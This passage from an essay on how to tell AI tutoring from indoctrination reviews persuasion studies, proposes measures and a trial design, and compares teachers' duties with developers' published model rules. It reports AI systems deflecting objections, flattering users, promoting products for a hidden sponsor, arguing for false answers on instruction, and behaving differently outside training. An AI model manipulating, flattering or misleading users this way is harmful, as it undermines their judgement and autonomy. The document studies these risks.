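The usual score is the change in a person's rating over a conversation. Suppose two pupils both start at 60 out of 100 on whether 16-year-olds should vote. An honest tutor takes one through the evidence for and against, and she ends at 80. The campaign tutor deflects the other's objections, tells her that only people who despise the young disagree, and also gets her to 80. Both pupils score +20, although only the second may have been indoctrinated. A score of zero doesn't rule out indoctrination, because a tutor could leave a pupil's opinion unchanged and still make her less willing to reconsider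 it.

Researchers could ask users about a belief again later, as Costello and colleagues did one to two months after conversations about the Trump and Kirk shootings, or ask how sure they are of it. Neither measure shows whether users can still change their minds, because an open-minded person can also hold a belief firmly for months.

### Belief switch and belief shift

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed way to score the two ratings. In the study, 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response, on a scale that didn't allow an answer of exactly 50. The researchers then subtracted 50 from every rating, so a positive number means the person leans towards the claim and a negative number means she leans against it. Her first adjusted rating is *x*₁, her second is *x*₂, and *a* is 1 if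 the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it.

- *Belief switch* is 1 if *x*₁ × *x*₂ is negative, which means she has changed sides, and 0 otherwise.
- *Belief shift* is *a* × (*x*₂ − *x*₁), which is how far she moved towards the AI's side.

If an AI argues against a claim and a user's rating of the claim drops from 60 to 45, her position relative to the midpoint of 50 goes from +10 to −5. She has shifted by 15 points and switched sides. A user whose rating drops from 80 to 76 has shifted by 4 points without switching.

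Measuring how far people shift can give a different result from counting how many switch sides. Responses in a neutral tone shifted people by 15.6 points on average, compared with 10.6 for responses that hedged, and made more people switch. Responses with phrases such as "undoubtedly" also shifted people more than hedged ones did (13.2 points), but they didn't make significantly more people switch, so a study that counted only switches would have missed their effect.

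Wu and colleagues also sorted the responses into five categories.

| Category | What the person did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Changed sides to agree with the AI | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Already agreed, and became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Gave the same rating | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% |

Some of the deviation that looks like stubbornness was misunderstanding. People misread which side the AI had taken in nearly a tenth of cases. When Wu and colleagues recalculated deviation using the side people thought the AI had taken, it fell to 12.2%. Anyone testing for closed-mindedness should therefore check that people understood a rebuttal before concluding that they ignored it.

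These categories still describe only how people's ratings changed. People gave their second rating straight after reading the response, and nobody later showed them evidence for the other side. "Reinforcement" could describe a pupil who found another good reason for her view or one who became a little less open to changing it.

### Five things to measure

To tell education from indoctrination, researchers have to keep testing people after the AI has moved them.

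| What to measure | One way to test it | Why the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response to later counter-evidence | Show her a good objection a month later and ask for a new rating | She may already know a good answer to it |
| Telling strong evidence from weak | Show some people a careful study and others an anecdote | She may judge evidence well on every subject except this one |
| Stating the other side | Ask for the best case against her view, and have people who hold that view mark it | She may have learned the case only to rebut it |
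| Willingness to seek the other side | Offer her several articles and record which she opens | She may have read the arguments before |
| Persistence after a source is discredited | Tell her, truthfully, that the AI got many facts wrong | She may have found better reasons since |

In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing an issue with each other. Those whose chatbot had opposed their view were significantly more likely to change their stance in the later discussion. Measuring stance changes in a later discussion is closer to the outcome test than taking a rating straight after the chat, though the chatbot may have unsettled people's views without making them better at judging arguments.

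When Costello and colleagues corrected the conspiracy theories that an AI had just promoted, they combined a rebuttal with an admission of the deception, so they tested two of the five things at once. To find out which one changed people's minds, researchers would have to give the rebuttal to one group and the admission to another.

People can also end up with truer beliefs without getting any better at judging claims. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill in recognising it.

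*Search or Chat?* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether people can state the other side. After reading about a debated topic, chatbot users gave an average of 2.77 new arguments and search engine users gave 2.58, a difference well within the margin of error. This count doesn't show how many arguments supported the other side, so someone would have to sort them by side.

It may be easier to ask people how open-minded they are. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a trial with 400 people in which an AI asked Socratic questions to make them more aware of the limits of their knowledge and more willing to revise their beliefs. A control group talked about something else for the same length of time, and the researchers required any effect to outlast the session. But the trial measured humility in general, so the same measure could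 miss a pupil who is humble about most things but not about the voting age.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when people learn that their adviser was biased. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search engine or an AI. When the AI had instructions to promote certain books, 61.2% of people chose one of those books, compared with 22.4% of those using the search engine. Everyone could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books the AI had been promoting, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points.

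Those who kept the book may simply have wanted to read it. An argument from an unreliable AI can still be sound, just as a book recommended by a biased shop assistant can still be good. Keeping a belief after its source has been discredited suggests closed-mindedness only if the person has no other reason for it, so researchers should also ask for her reasons.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. Group A talks to an AI that argues that lowering the voting age raises turnout, while the control group talks to the same AI about gardening. Afterwards, group A thinks the claim is 80% likely and the control group thinks it is 60% likely. A before-and-after study would end with this measurement and report an effect of 20 points.

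These researchers then show everyone the same good rebuttal. Group A falls 4 points to 76%, and the control group falls 15 points to 45%, so group A moves 4/15, or about 0.27, times as far.

This ratio is a little unfair to group A, because the same evidence should not move everyone by the same number of percentage points. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence, works with odds instead. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

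new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

Two people who give a piece of evidence the same weight will therefore move by the same amount in log-odds, wherever they start.

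| | Belief | Odds | Log-odds | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% to 76% | 4.00 to 3.17 | 1.39 to 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Control group | 60% to 45% | 1.50 to 0.82 | 0.41 to −0.20 | 0.61 |

On this scale the ratio is about 0.39. If group A had given the rebuttal as much weight as the control group did, its average would have fallen to about 69%. A real study should do the calculation for each person, since an average can hide a few people who changed their minds completely. The study would also need a rule for people who answer 100%, because their log-odds are infinite.

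A ratio as low as 0.39 could come from indoctrination that made group A closed-minded or from a good lesson, because the weight a person should give to evidence depends on what she already knows. Suppose the rebuttal says that turnout fell at one country's second election after it lowered the voting age. If the AI had already told group A about this, and explained that turnout fell in every age group that year, even an open-minded person would hardly change her view.

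### Adding a weak rebuttal

To help separate the two explanations, the researchers could show a random half of each group a weak rebuttal instead, such as a letter from a man whose 16-year-old nephew finds politics boring. The table gives two possible results for group A.

| | Strong rebuttal | Weak rebuttal | Falls in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 60% to 45% | 60% to 57% | 0.61 and 0.12 |
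| Group A, weighing the evidence | 80% to 76% | 80% to 79% | 0.23 and 0.06 |
| Group A, not weighing it | 80% to 76% | 80% to 76% | 0.23 and 0.23 |

If group A moves less than the control group but still moves nearly four times as far for the strong rebuttal as for the weak one, its members may be weighing the evidence and already have a partial answer to the strong rebuttal. If they drop the same 4 points whichever rebuttal they get, they may only be trying to be polite to the researchers.

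If neither the strong nor the weak rebuttal changed group A's views at all, the group might be closed-minded or might have complete answers to both. The researchers could then use the transcripts to find a strong objection that the AI never discussed, and present it to group A. If that didn't change the group's views either, an insulating warning of the kind Ranalli describes would be a more likely explanation than a good answer.

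Such a study would have to be large. If people's changes in log-odds had a standard deviation of 1, the researchers would need to show each rebuttal to about 530 people in group A to have an 80% chance of detecting that the group weighed the evidence.

### People who change their minds too easily

Someone who gives in to every argument isn't closed-minded, but her beliefs don't respond to evidence either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn how much to trust an AI. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false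 things.

On the first four questions, helpful advisers always argued for the right answer and unhelpful ones for the wrong answer. On the fifth, every adviser argued against the person's own answer, so the researchers could see how much an adviser's record affected people's trust in it.

The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the right answer after each conversation. The 128 students in the second got no such feedback. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or just read a one-line hint. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI had to talk the student out of a right answer. The fourth compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone they advised got feedback. The table shows how often the AI persuaded people on the fifth question after a conversation.

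| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful AI | Unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: answers people were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: answers people were unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: right answers people were sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: right answers people were sure of | No | 38% | 48% |
| 4: answers people were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% (right half the time) |

Without feedback, people trusted an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had always been right. The first persuaded 48% of people and the second 38%, but the difference is not statistically significant. Hints persuaded only 16% to 19% without feedback, so the conversation mattered more than the bare recommendation. Human advisers gained little from a good record, succeeding 51% of the time after being consistently right and 45% after being right half the time.

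The students in the third experiment started out right and, on average, 95% confident, but without feedback the unhelpful AI still persuaded nearly half of them to change their minds. A before-and-after measure might count this as open-mindedness, so a test of openness has to include bad arguments that people ought to resist.

Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful AI only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it persuaded 61% of them. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who said they had expertise in a subject were not.

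Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds that she came to agree with it were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for how she had begun the conversation. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who were already inclined to agree. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet GPT-5 was still very persuasive.

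The AI was only somewhat more successful when it argued for the right answer. In conversations where its record couldn't distort the comparison, it succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. The researchers estimate that this gap was only about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their own answers, but 17 points with people who were 90% confident. The gap came mainly from people who were confidently right and resisted a false argument. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

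These were short conversations, mostly with students who had no financial reason to be accurate, and the researchers measured the effects immediately. People may also defend their political views more firmly than their beliefs about physics. But political questions seldom have answers that can be checked, so the results without feedback are probably more relevant to indoctrination.

### Benchmarks that score the model

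Testing users is slow and expensive, so developers often test the model alone with a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks and scoring rules. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure whether AI assistants support people's ability to direct their own lives. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

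The researchers used GPT-4.1 to invent users' messages and kept 500 for each behaviour. They sent these to 25 models and had another model, o3, mark each reply by deducting points from 10. For example, a simulated student asks for help working out why a statistic keeps falling, without a direct explanation. A model loses 7 points for giving a complete answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. Average scores for the six behaviours ranged from 24% to 42%, though newer models may behave differently.

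Such a benchmark is cheap enough to run on every new model and can reveal changes that a company might not advertise. For instance, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. o3's scores also agreed with the average of several human raters better than individual raters' scores did, so the scoring is less arbitrary than it might seem.

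But a good score can't show that users remain open-minded, because the test involves no real users. A tutor that asked the leading questions about eating meat could get close to full marks for encouraging learning, since it guides with questions and never states the answer. Each test also covers only one reply, so it would miss a tutor that gradually teaches a pupil to distrust everyone else.

The test of value manipulation was designed to avoid controversial subjects, so the researchers gave the simulated users odd values, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, and took off points if the model steered them towards something conventional like money. Anthropic's models did best across the six behaviours but worst on this one, with 25.1%. That score is weak evidence of whether they would push a pupil towards a political view. A model could also score well by going along with whatever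 a user already wants.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets, and suggest randomised trials in education to measure how the behaviours affect people. If pupils whose tutors scored higher were also better at weighing counter-evidence months later, the benchmark would be a useful shortcut for estimating a tutor's effect on that skill. Until someone tests this, researchers can use the benchmark to help decide which tutors to study first.

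### A study that could answer the question

A better study would begin with adults and a question where a mistaken belief would do little harm, such as whether a four-day school week improves results. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four AI systems for 20 minutes a week over six weeks:

- a tutor that presents both sides
- a tutor that argues for one side but answers objections honestly
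- a tutor that argues for the same side and deflects objections
- a tutor that teaches an unrelated subject.

A month after the last session, someone with no visible connection to the tutor would show each participant a rebuttal. It might be a strong one that the tutor had discussed, a strong one it had never mentioned, or a weak one. The researchers would check that participants understood the rebuttal, record how far their belief moved in log-odds, ask them to state the best case for the other side, and let them choose some articles to read. Participants would learn how many of the tutor's claims had been false only after all this, because learning it earlier could affect the other results.

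Researchers should decide in advance what would count as closing people's minds. One reasonable rule is that a tutor fails if its users change their views much less than the control group in response to strong rebuttals the tutor never discussed, change them no more for strong rebuttals than for weak ones, and avoid articles by the other side. Requiring all three signs makes researchers less likely to mistake well-informed people for indoctrinated ones.

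The main ethical difficulty is that the study might close somebody's mind. Researchers who mislead people usually explain the deception afterwards. Jones and colleagues warned people on the consent form that their study involved some deception, and told them the correct answers at the end. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues later invited participants to read an explanation of the experiment, and 1,469 did, spending a median of 109 seconds on it. But someone whom a tutor has taught to dismiss critics may also dismiss the researchers' explanation.

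The researchers should therefore start with one session, explain the deception immediately afterwards and check that people's beliefs recover. Costello and colleagues' correction worked after a single conversation, but that doesn't show that a correction would work after six weeks. If the explanation began to fail as the sessions went on, the researchers should stop using the tutor that deflects objections and offer its users more help. Participants would also have to agree in advance to some deception without being told exactly what was being tested, because anyone who knows that a study is about open-mindedness will probably try to seem open-minded.

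Researchers shouldn't test a tutor designed to deflect objections on children. They could compare two tutors that a school would be willing to use anyway, if the parents consent and the pupils agree. That would help the school choose between them, but it wouldn't show how much harm a worse tutor could do. To learn that, researchers would have to follow children who already use a worse tutor, and they would struggle to separate its influence from that of the families and schools that chose it.

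## Which duties of teachers apply to AI

Schools can't wait for trials like that before choosing an AI tutor, and they don't run such trials on teachers either. They mostly rely on teachers to follow professional duties that make students less likely to become closed-minded. Each duty applies to AI only as far as the reason for it does. A language model probably can't owe anyone anything, so the duties fall on the people who build the system, sell it or choose it for a class.

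Two developers have published long accounts of how their models should behave, and both partly overlap with teachers' duties. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, describes the values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in August 2026.

### Knowing the subject and admitting ignorance

Pupils believe most of what a teacher tells them because they can't check it. A teacher who bluffs gives them a wrong answer and also a wrong idea of how much anyone knows. This reason not to bluff applies more strongly to AI. A chemistry teacher asked about medieval law knows that the question is outside her subject, and the class can hear her hesitate. A general assistant has no particular subject, so no question falls outside it, and its guesses read as smoothly as its facts.

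The chemistry teacher can also promise to find out and tell the pupil on Thursday. An assistant may never interact with the pupil again, so it has to tell her straight away where she could look for the answer.

Anthropic wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. That seems right, since the medical profession was once wrong about ulcers. But a tutor that rejects the official view may do so in thousands of classrooms, so it should tell pupils when it does this and why. The August changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on questions with a false premise. For example, if a pupil asks why Einstein failed maths at school, the tutor should say that he didn't.

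An AI tutor told to be modest may express doubt about the wrong topics. To prevent this, a designer would ask it each question on the syllabus many times, compare its answers with the correct ones, and have it warn pupils about the topics on which it is unreliable.

### Giving reasons suited to the learner

If a pupil can't follow a reason, she accepts the conclusion only because somebody clever seems to have proved it. Teachers therefore look for a reason she can judge, even if experts rely on a different one. An AI tutor can be good at this, since it can keep explaining fractions in new ways. But it may have only one typed question from which to judge what she understands, whereas a teacher who has taught her for three years knows that she nods when she is lost.

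Without other information, Anthropic has Claude treat a user as an adult member of the public. This affects what Claude can honestly leave unsaid, as well as how difficult its explanations should be. Anthropic thinks Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that Claude is describing the practice and the user can always ask. Most adults will understand that, but an eight-year-old who asks about the Death card may think Claude is telling her what will happen. A tutor for young children should say that this is what people who read tarot cards believe.

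An adult who asks an assistant when the clocks go back hasn't asked for a lesson on daylight saving, and an assistant that insisted on giving one would be treating her like a child. The assistant owes her only a correct answer, with reasons if she wants them. A tutor, by contrast, should first find out what the pupil knows, then offer a reason or two and check that she can use them before adding more.

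### Presenting live disagreements fairly

Pupils have to attend class, and their families hold differing political views, so it would be unfair for a teacher to recruit them for her own side. The same applies to an AI tutor that a school assigns. The duty is less obvious for an assistant that adults choose, but Anthropic and OpenAI both accept it there too, at least by default. Anthropic's constitution keeps the company's rule against volunteering political opinions and compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a balance that includes not steering users "with an agenda".

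A business that builds on Claude can change these defaults, for example by switching off balanced perspectives to offer debate practice. The group behind the campaign tutor would like to switch them off too. Anthropic does forbid dishonest persuasion against users' interests, whatever the business wants, and it counts selective emphasis as a form of deception. A one-sided essay is acceptable because both Claude and the user know that it isn't Claude's sincere view. Members of a debating club know this, but the campaign group's pupils don't. Claude may see much the same instruction in both cases and be unable to tell which group it is talking to.

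OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. That is true for users who give the instruction themselves. But in an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also let outside developers override such defaults, which they can do in a system prompt that pupils never see. A school's tutor should therefore stay balanced by default and show an on-screen label whenever a teacher has asked it to argue one side.

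### Not exploiting affection or authority

Children want their teachers to like them, and some will believe things to please a teacher they admire. The duty not to exploit this depends on the pupil's feelings rather than the teacher's, so it applies even to a machine without feelings. The duty may matter more for AI, because an AI tutor can give one child its full attention at any hour, while a teacher divides hers among 30 children during the school day. The tutor's maker can also measure which kinds of praise bring the child back.

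Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and it doesn't let businesses instruct Claude to manipulate users psychologically against their own interests. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its rules, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section is root-level, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which leaves the company to decide what time is beneficial.

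Anthropic treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. The flattering tutor does badly on this test, because few pupils would be pleased to hear "I called you mature so that you'd keep talking to me." But a teacher who tells a struggling pupil that she nearly has the answer, because it is true, could comfortably explain why she said it.

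The rule is weaker once the influence has succeeded, because someone who has been thoroughly indoctrinated may be grateful for it and think her teachers did whatever was needed to save her from error. It would be better to ask how she would have reacted before the influence began. In practice, a designer can have the tutor praise a pupil's work but never her opinions, cite sources instead of claiming expertise, and let her leave without pressing her to stay.

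### Working toward the learner's independence

Teachers try to make themselves unnecessary because their pupils will leave school and have to manage without them. But if a pupil will have an AI assistant for the rest of her life, it isn't obvious that she needs to learn to manage without it, any more than she needs to do long division by hand.

For many skills that is a fair point. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code and doesn't care to learn how to write it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve. But she still has to judge for herself whether to trust the assistant. Anthropic compares healthy dependence on AI to dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, provided that people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. The students whom Jones and colleagues tested didn't meet that condition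 without feedback, so somebody may have to design for it.

In the constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to foster independent thinking, point out things people may not want to hear and avoid "empty validation". This goes further than a trait Anthropic published earlier, under which it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Anthropic describes the constitution as the final authority on Claude's character, so a tutor built on Claude should be free to ask a pupil for the best argument against her own view.

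Whoever sets up an AI tutor has mostly decided whether a pupil gets hints or answers. In an example in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a developer instructs the model to guide a ninth-grade algebra student one step at a time without giving the solution, and this instruction outranks the student's request. This is reasonable because the student is there to learn algebra. A good designer would also have the tutor withdraw hints as she improves and occasionally ask her to check one of its claims in another source. An AI should treat adults this way only if they ask for it.

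### Answering to parents, colleagues and the public

Pupils can't easily judge their own teachers, so other adults have to do it. Parents look at homework, colleagues hear what goes on next door, and a head teacher can ask why a lesson went as it did. Pupils who use an AI tutor need this protection just as much. The tutor will produce an explanation if a parent asks for one, but it can't promise to do better next term, so somebody at the company or the school has to take responsibility for that.

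If parents and teachers could read every conversation, students who are embarrassed about a taboo idea wouldn't raise it with an AI tutor. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship*, an essay that is otherwise sceptical of AI teachers, concedes that a student who is too embarrassed to raise such an idea with a judgmental teacher is probably better off with an AI tutor than with the message board 4chan. A better remedy would be to publish the system prompt, let parents put their own questions to the tutor, give outside auditors a sample of conversations without names, and appoint a person to handle complaints.

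Anthropic lets businesses keep their system prompts confidential, although Claude isn't allowed to deny having one. That is reasonable for an airline's customer service, but a teacher couldn't refuse to tell parents what she had decided to teach.

The developers also don't answer to outsiders the way a school does. OpenAI invites public feedback on the Model Spec and says it has made many changes as a result, but staff from across the company approve the final text. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing its constitution or who has to approve the changes. He thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, which is sensible, but Anthropic could say who amends it and still keep it easy to amend.

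### One model in place of many teachers

A small political lean is tolerable in a teacher partly because her pupils will have other teachers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each teacher nudges her pupils' politics one point left or right on a 100-point scale, with equal probability. After 25 teachers, about three in four pupils will be within five points of where they started. Some will have moved left and others right, so the national average will hardly have changed. If one AI tutor replaced all 25 teachers and gave the same one-point nudge each time, every pupil would move 25 points in the same direction.

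Real nudges probably don't add up so neatly, and teachers aren't as independent as this assumes. They attend similar colleges and use the same textbooks, and a national curriculum is uniform on purpose. AI isn't perfectly uniform either, because there are several developers and a model's answers vary. Still, Ceron and colleagues found the same leftward lean in all the training datasets they examined, so a pupil who changes tutors may not get a different slant.

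Anthropic makes a version of this argument. Because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and Anthropic worries about a "homogenization of views". It also suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and treating the reply as a policy for all of them. Its example is about dangerous household chemicals, but the exercise also works for the voting age. A teacher might reasonably tell one class that she would lower it, if she invites objections, but a developer has to consider whether it wants every pupil who asks to hear the same opinion.

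OpenAI promised in 2025 not to allow its models to be used for "scaled" manipulation. That promise would cover a government that deliberately slanted a national tutor. It wouldn't obviously cover the assistant that leans to one side, which reaches just as many people without anyone manipulating them.

Uniformity also removes a safeguard against people in power. Anthropic observes that those who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many people to cooperate, and it wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help. But copies of one model aren't independent of each other in the way that thousands of teachers are, so they will tend to all refuse or all comply. Whoever can retrain the model can also remove all the refusals at once.

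A developer that finds a slant in an AI tutor can correct it for every pupil at once, while retraining every teacher in a country would take far longer. Giving pupils tutors with different slants would restore variety and keep the whole country from shifting toward the same views, but each pupil would still have a slanted tutor. Schools would do better to measure the slant, correct it, and make sure that pupils also discuss contested subjects with several people.

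### Gaps in the rules, and how to check compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic together cover honesty, manipulation and independent thinking fairly thoroughly, but they say less about the duties that depend on knowing a particular child. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that encourage the model to involve parents and other trusted adults when a serious risk arises. These principles treat parents as a valuable source of help, but don't require the company to explain to them what it teaches. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults and tells Claude to use judgement if it seems to be talking to a child.

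The larger gap is in tutors that other companies build on these models. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It gives outside developers more freedom, and in 2025 it justified this by trusting that developers who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That reasoning doesn't apply to pupils whose school has assigned the tutor, because they can't switch to another one as an adult customer can.

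Published rules also describe how a company wants its model to behave, which may differ from how the model does behave. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the Model Spec, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or miss situations that come up only in real use. A model may also behave well in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. To track these gaps, OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's claims as possible, with a few examples each. Newer models comply better, and OpenAI thinks only a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by recent rules. The tests are useful, but OpenAI wrote both the tests and the rules, and a few examples can't show how a model treats one pupil over a year.

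An outside auditor should test the tutor as the school has set it up, because a system prompt can undo what the developer promised. To test its knowledge, she could ask questions that nobody can answer and see whether it admits that. To test its explanations, she could pose as pupils of different ages who keep saying that they don't understand. She could test fairness by making matched requests from opposing sides, and say goodbye a hundred times to see whether the tutor tries to make children stay. Independence takes longer to test, since somebody has to compare what pupils can do without the tutor before and after a term. Accountability is the easiest to test, because she only has to send in a complaint and see who replies.

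### Whether teaching norms need a relationship

All this assumes that a teacher's duties can apply where there is no teacher. Western University's essay, which responds to proposals like Hollis Robbins's, gives a reason to doubt this. Robbins, an American university administrator, would have AI deliver all general education courses and keep some teachers on as mentors.

The essay starts from the idea that education is a social relationship, in which teachers and students share goals and hold themselves to each other's expectations. Good teachers demonstrate skills, such as building an argument, and also show what it is like to be committed to a standard, such as answering objections made in good faith. Students feel that the teacher expects the same of them and will be disappointed if they don't try. An AI can demonstrate the skill but not the commitment, because it lacks the mental states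 that commitment requires. And because students know there is no person behind the AI, its confidence in them can't motivate them as a teacher's can. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave a similar warning in 1977 about using his therapy chatbot with patients.

A sceptic could extend the essay's argument to indoctrination, though the essay isn't about that. If the norms of teaching come from the relationship, and an AI can't have one, then an AI tutor can't break those norms. It would just be a product, which could be faulty or falsely advertised but would have no duties.

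That doesn't follow for most of the duties, because they have other sources. A textbook author never meets her readers, but she owes them accuracy because they can't check what she writes. The duty not to exploit affection requires only that the pupil feel it. The essay itself describes people who treat chatbot companions as friends or romantic partners without getting the benefits of a real relationship. A pupil who is fond of her AI tutor could similarly face the risks of attachment to a teacher without the benefits, which is a reason to hold the tutor's makers to this duty more strictly.

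The argument that students know nobody is there when they use an AI is also weaker than it seems, because many six-year-olds may not be sure of this, and adults who are sure can still respond to praise, as the experiments on sycophancy suggest.

The argument is more convincing about what a machine can't supply. When a teacher admits that a 14-year-old has found a flaw in her argument, she loses a little pride, and the class sees that she cares more about getting it right. An AI tutor loses nothing by conceding, and a sycophantic one concedes to everybody. Pupils might learn from it how to give way to a good objection without learning why anyone would want to. This matters less in maths, where pupils tutored by LearnLM under supervision did about as well as those with human tutors. For contested questions, a school could use the AI tutor to teach pupils the facts and arguments, and have a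 teacher lead the discussion.

| Duty | Reason in teaching | Does it transfer to AI? | What a designer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the subject and admit ignorance | Pupils can't check what they hear | Yes, more strongly: guesses read like facts | Test the whole syllabus repeatedly and flag unreliable topics |
| Give reasons suited to the learner | A reason she can't follow is bare authority | Yes for pupils; adults may only want the answer | Find out what a pupil knows first; answer adults first |
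| Present live disagreements fairly | Pupils have to be there | Yes, more strictly: one lean reaches everyone | Keep balance on, and label any one-sided exercise |
| Don't exploit affection or authority | Pupils may believe things to please a teacher | Yes: it depends on the pupil's feelings | Praise work, not opinions, and let her leave freely |
| Work toward independence | Pupils leave their teachers behind | Partly: adults may choose to rely on AI, but must judge when to trust it | Withdraw hints over time, and have pupils check claims elsewhere |
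| Answer to parents, colleagues and the public | Pupils can't easily judge their teachers | Yes, but people have to do the answering | Publish the prompt, admit auditors and appoint someone to handle complaints |
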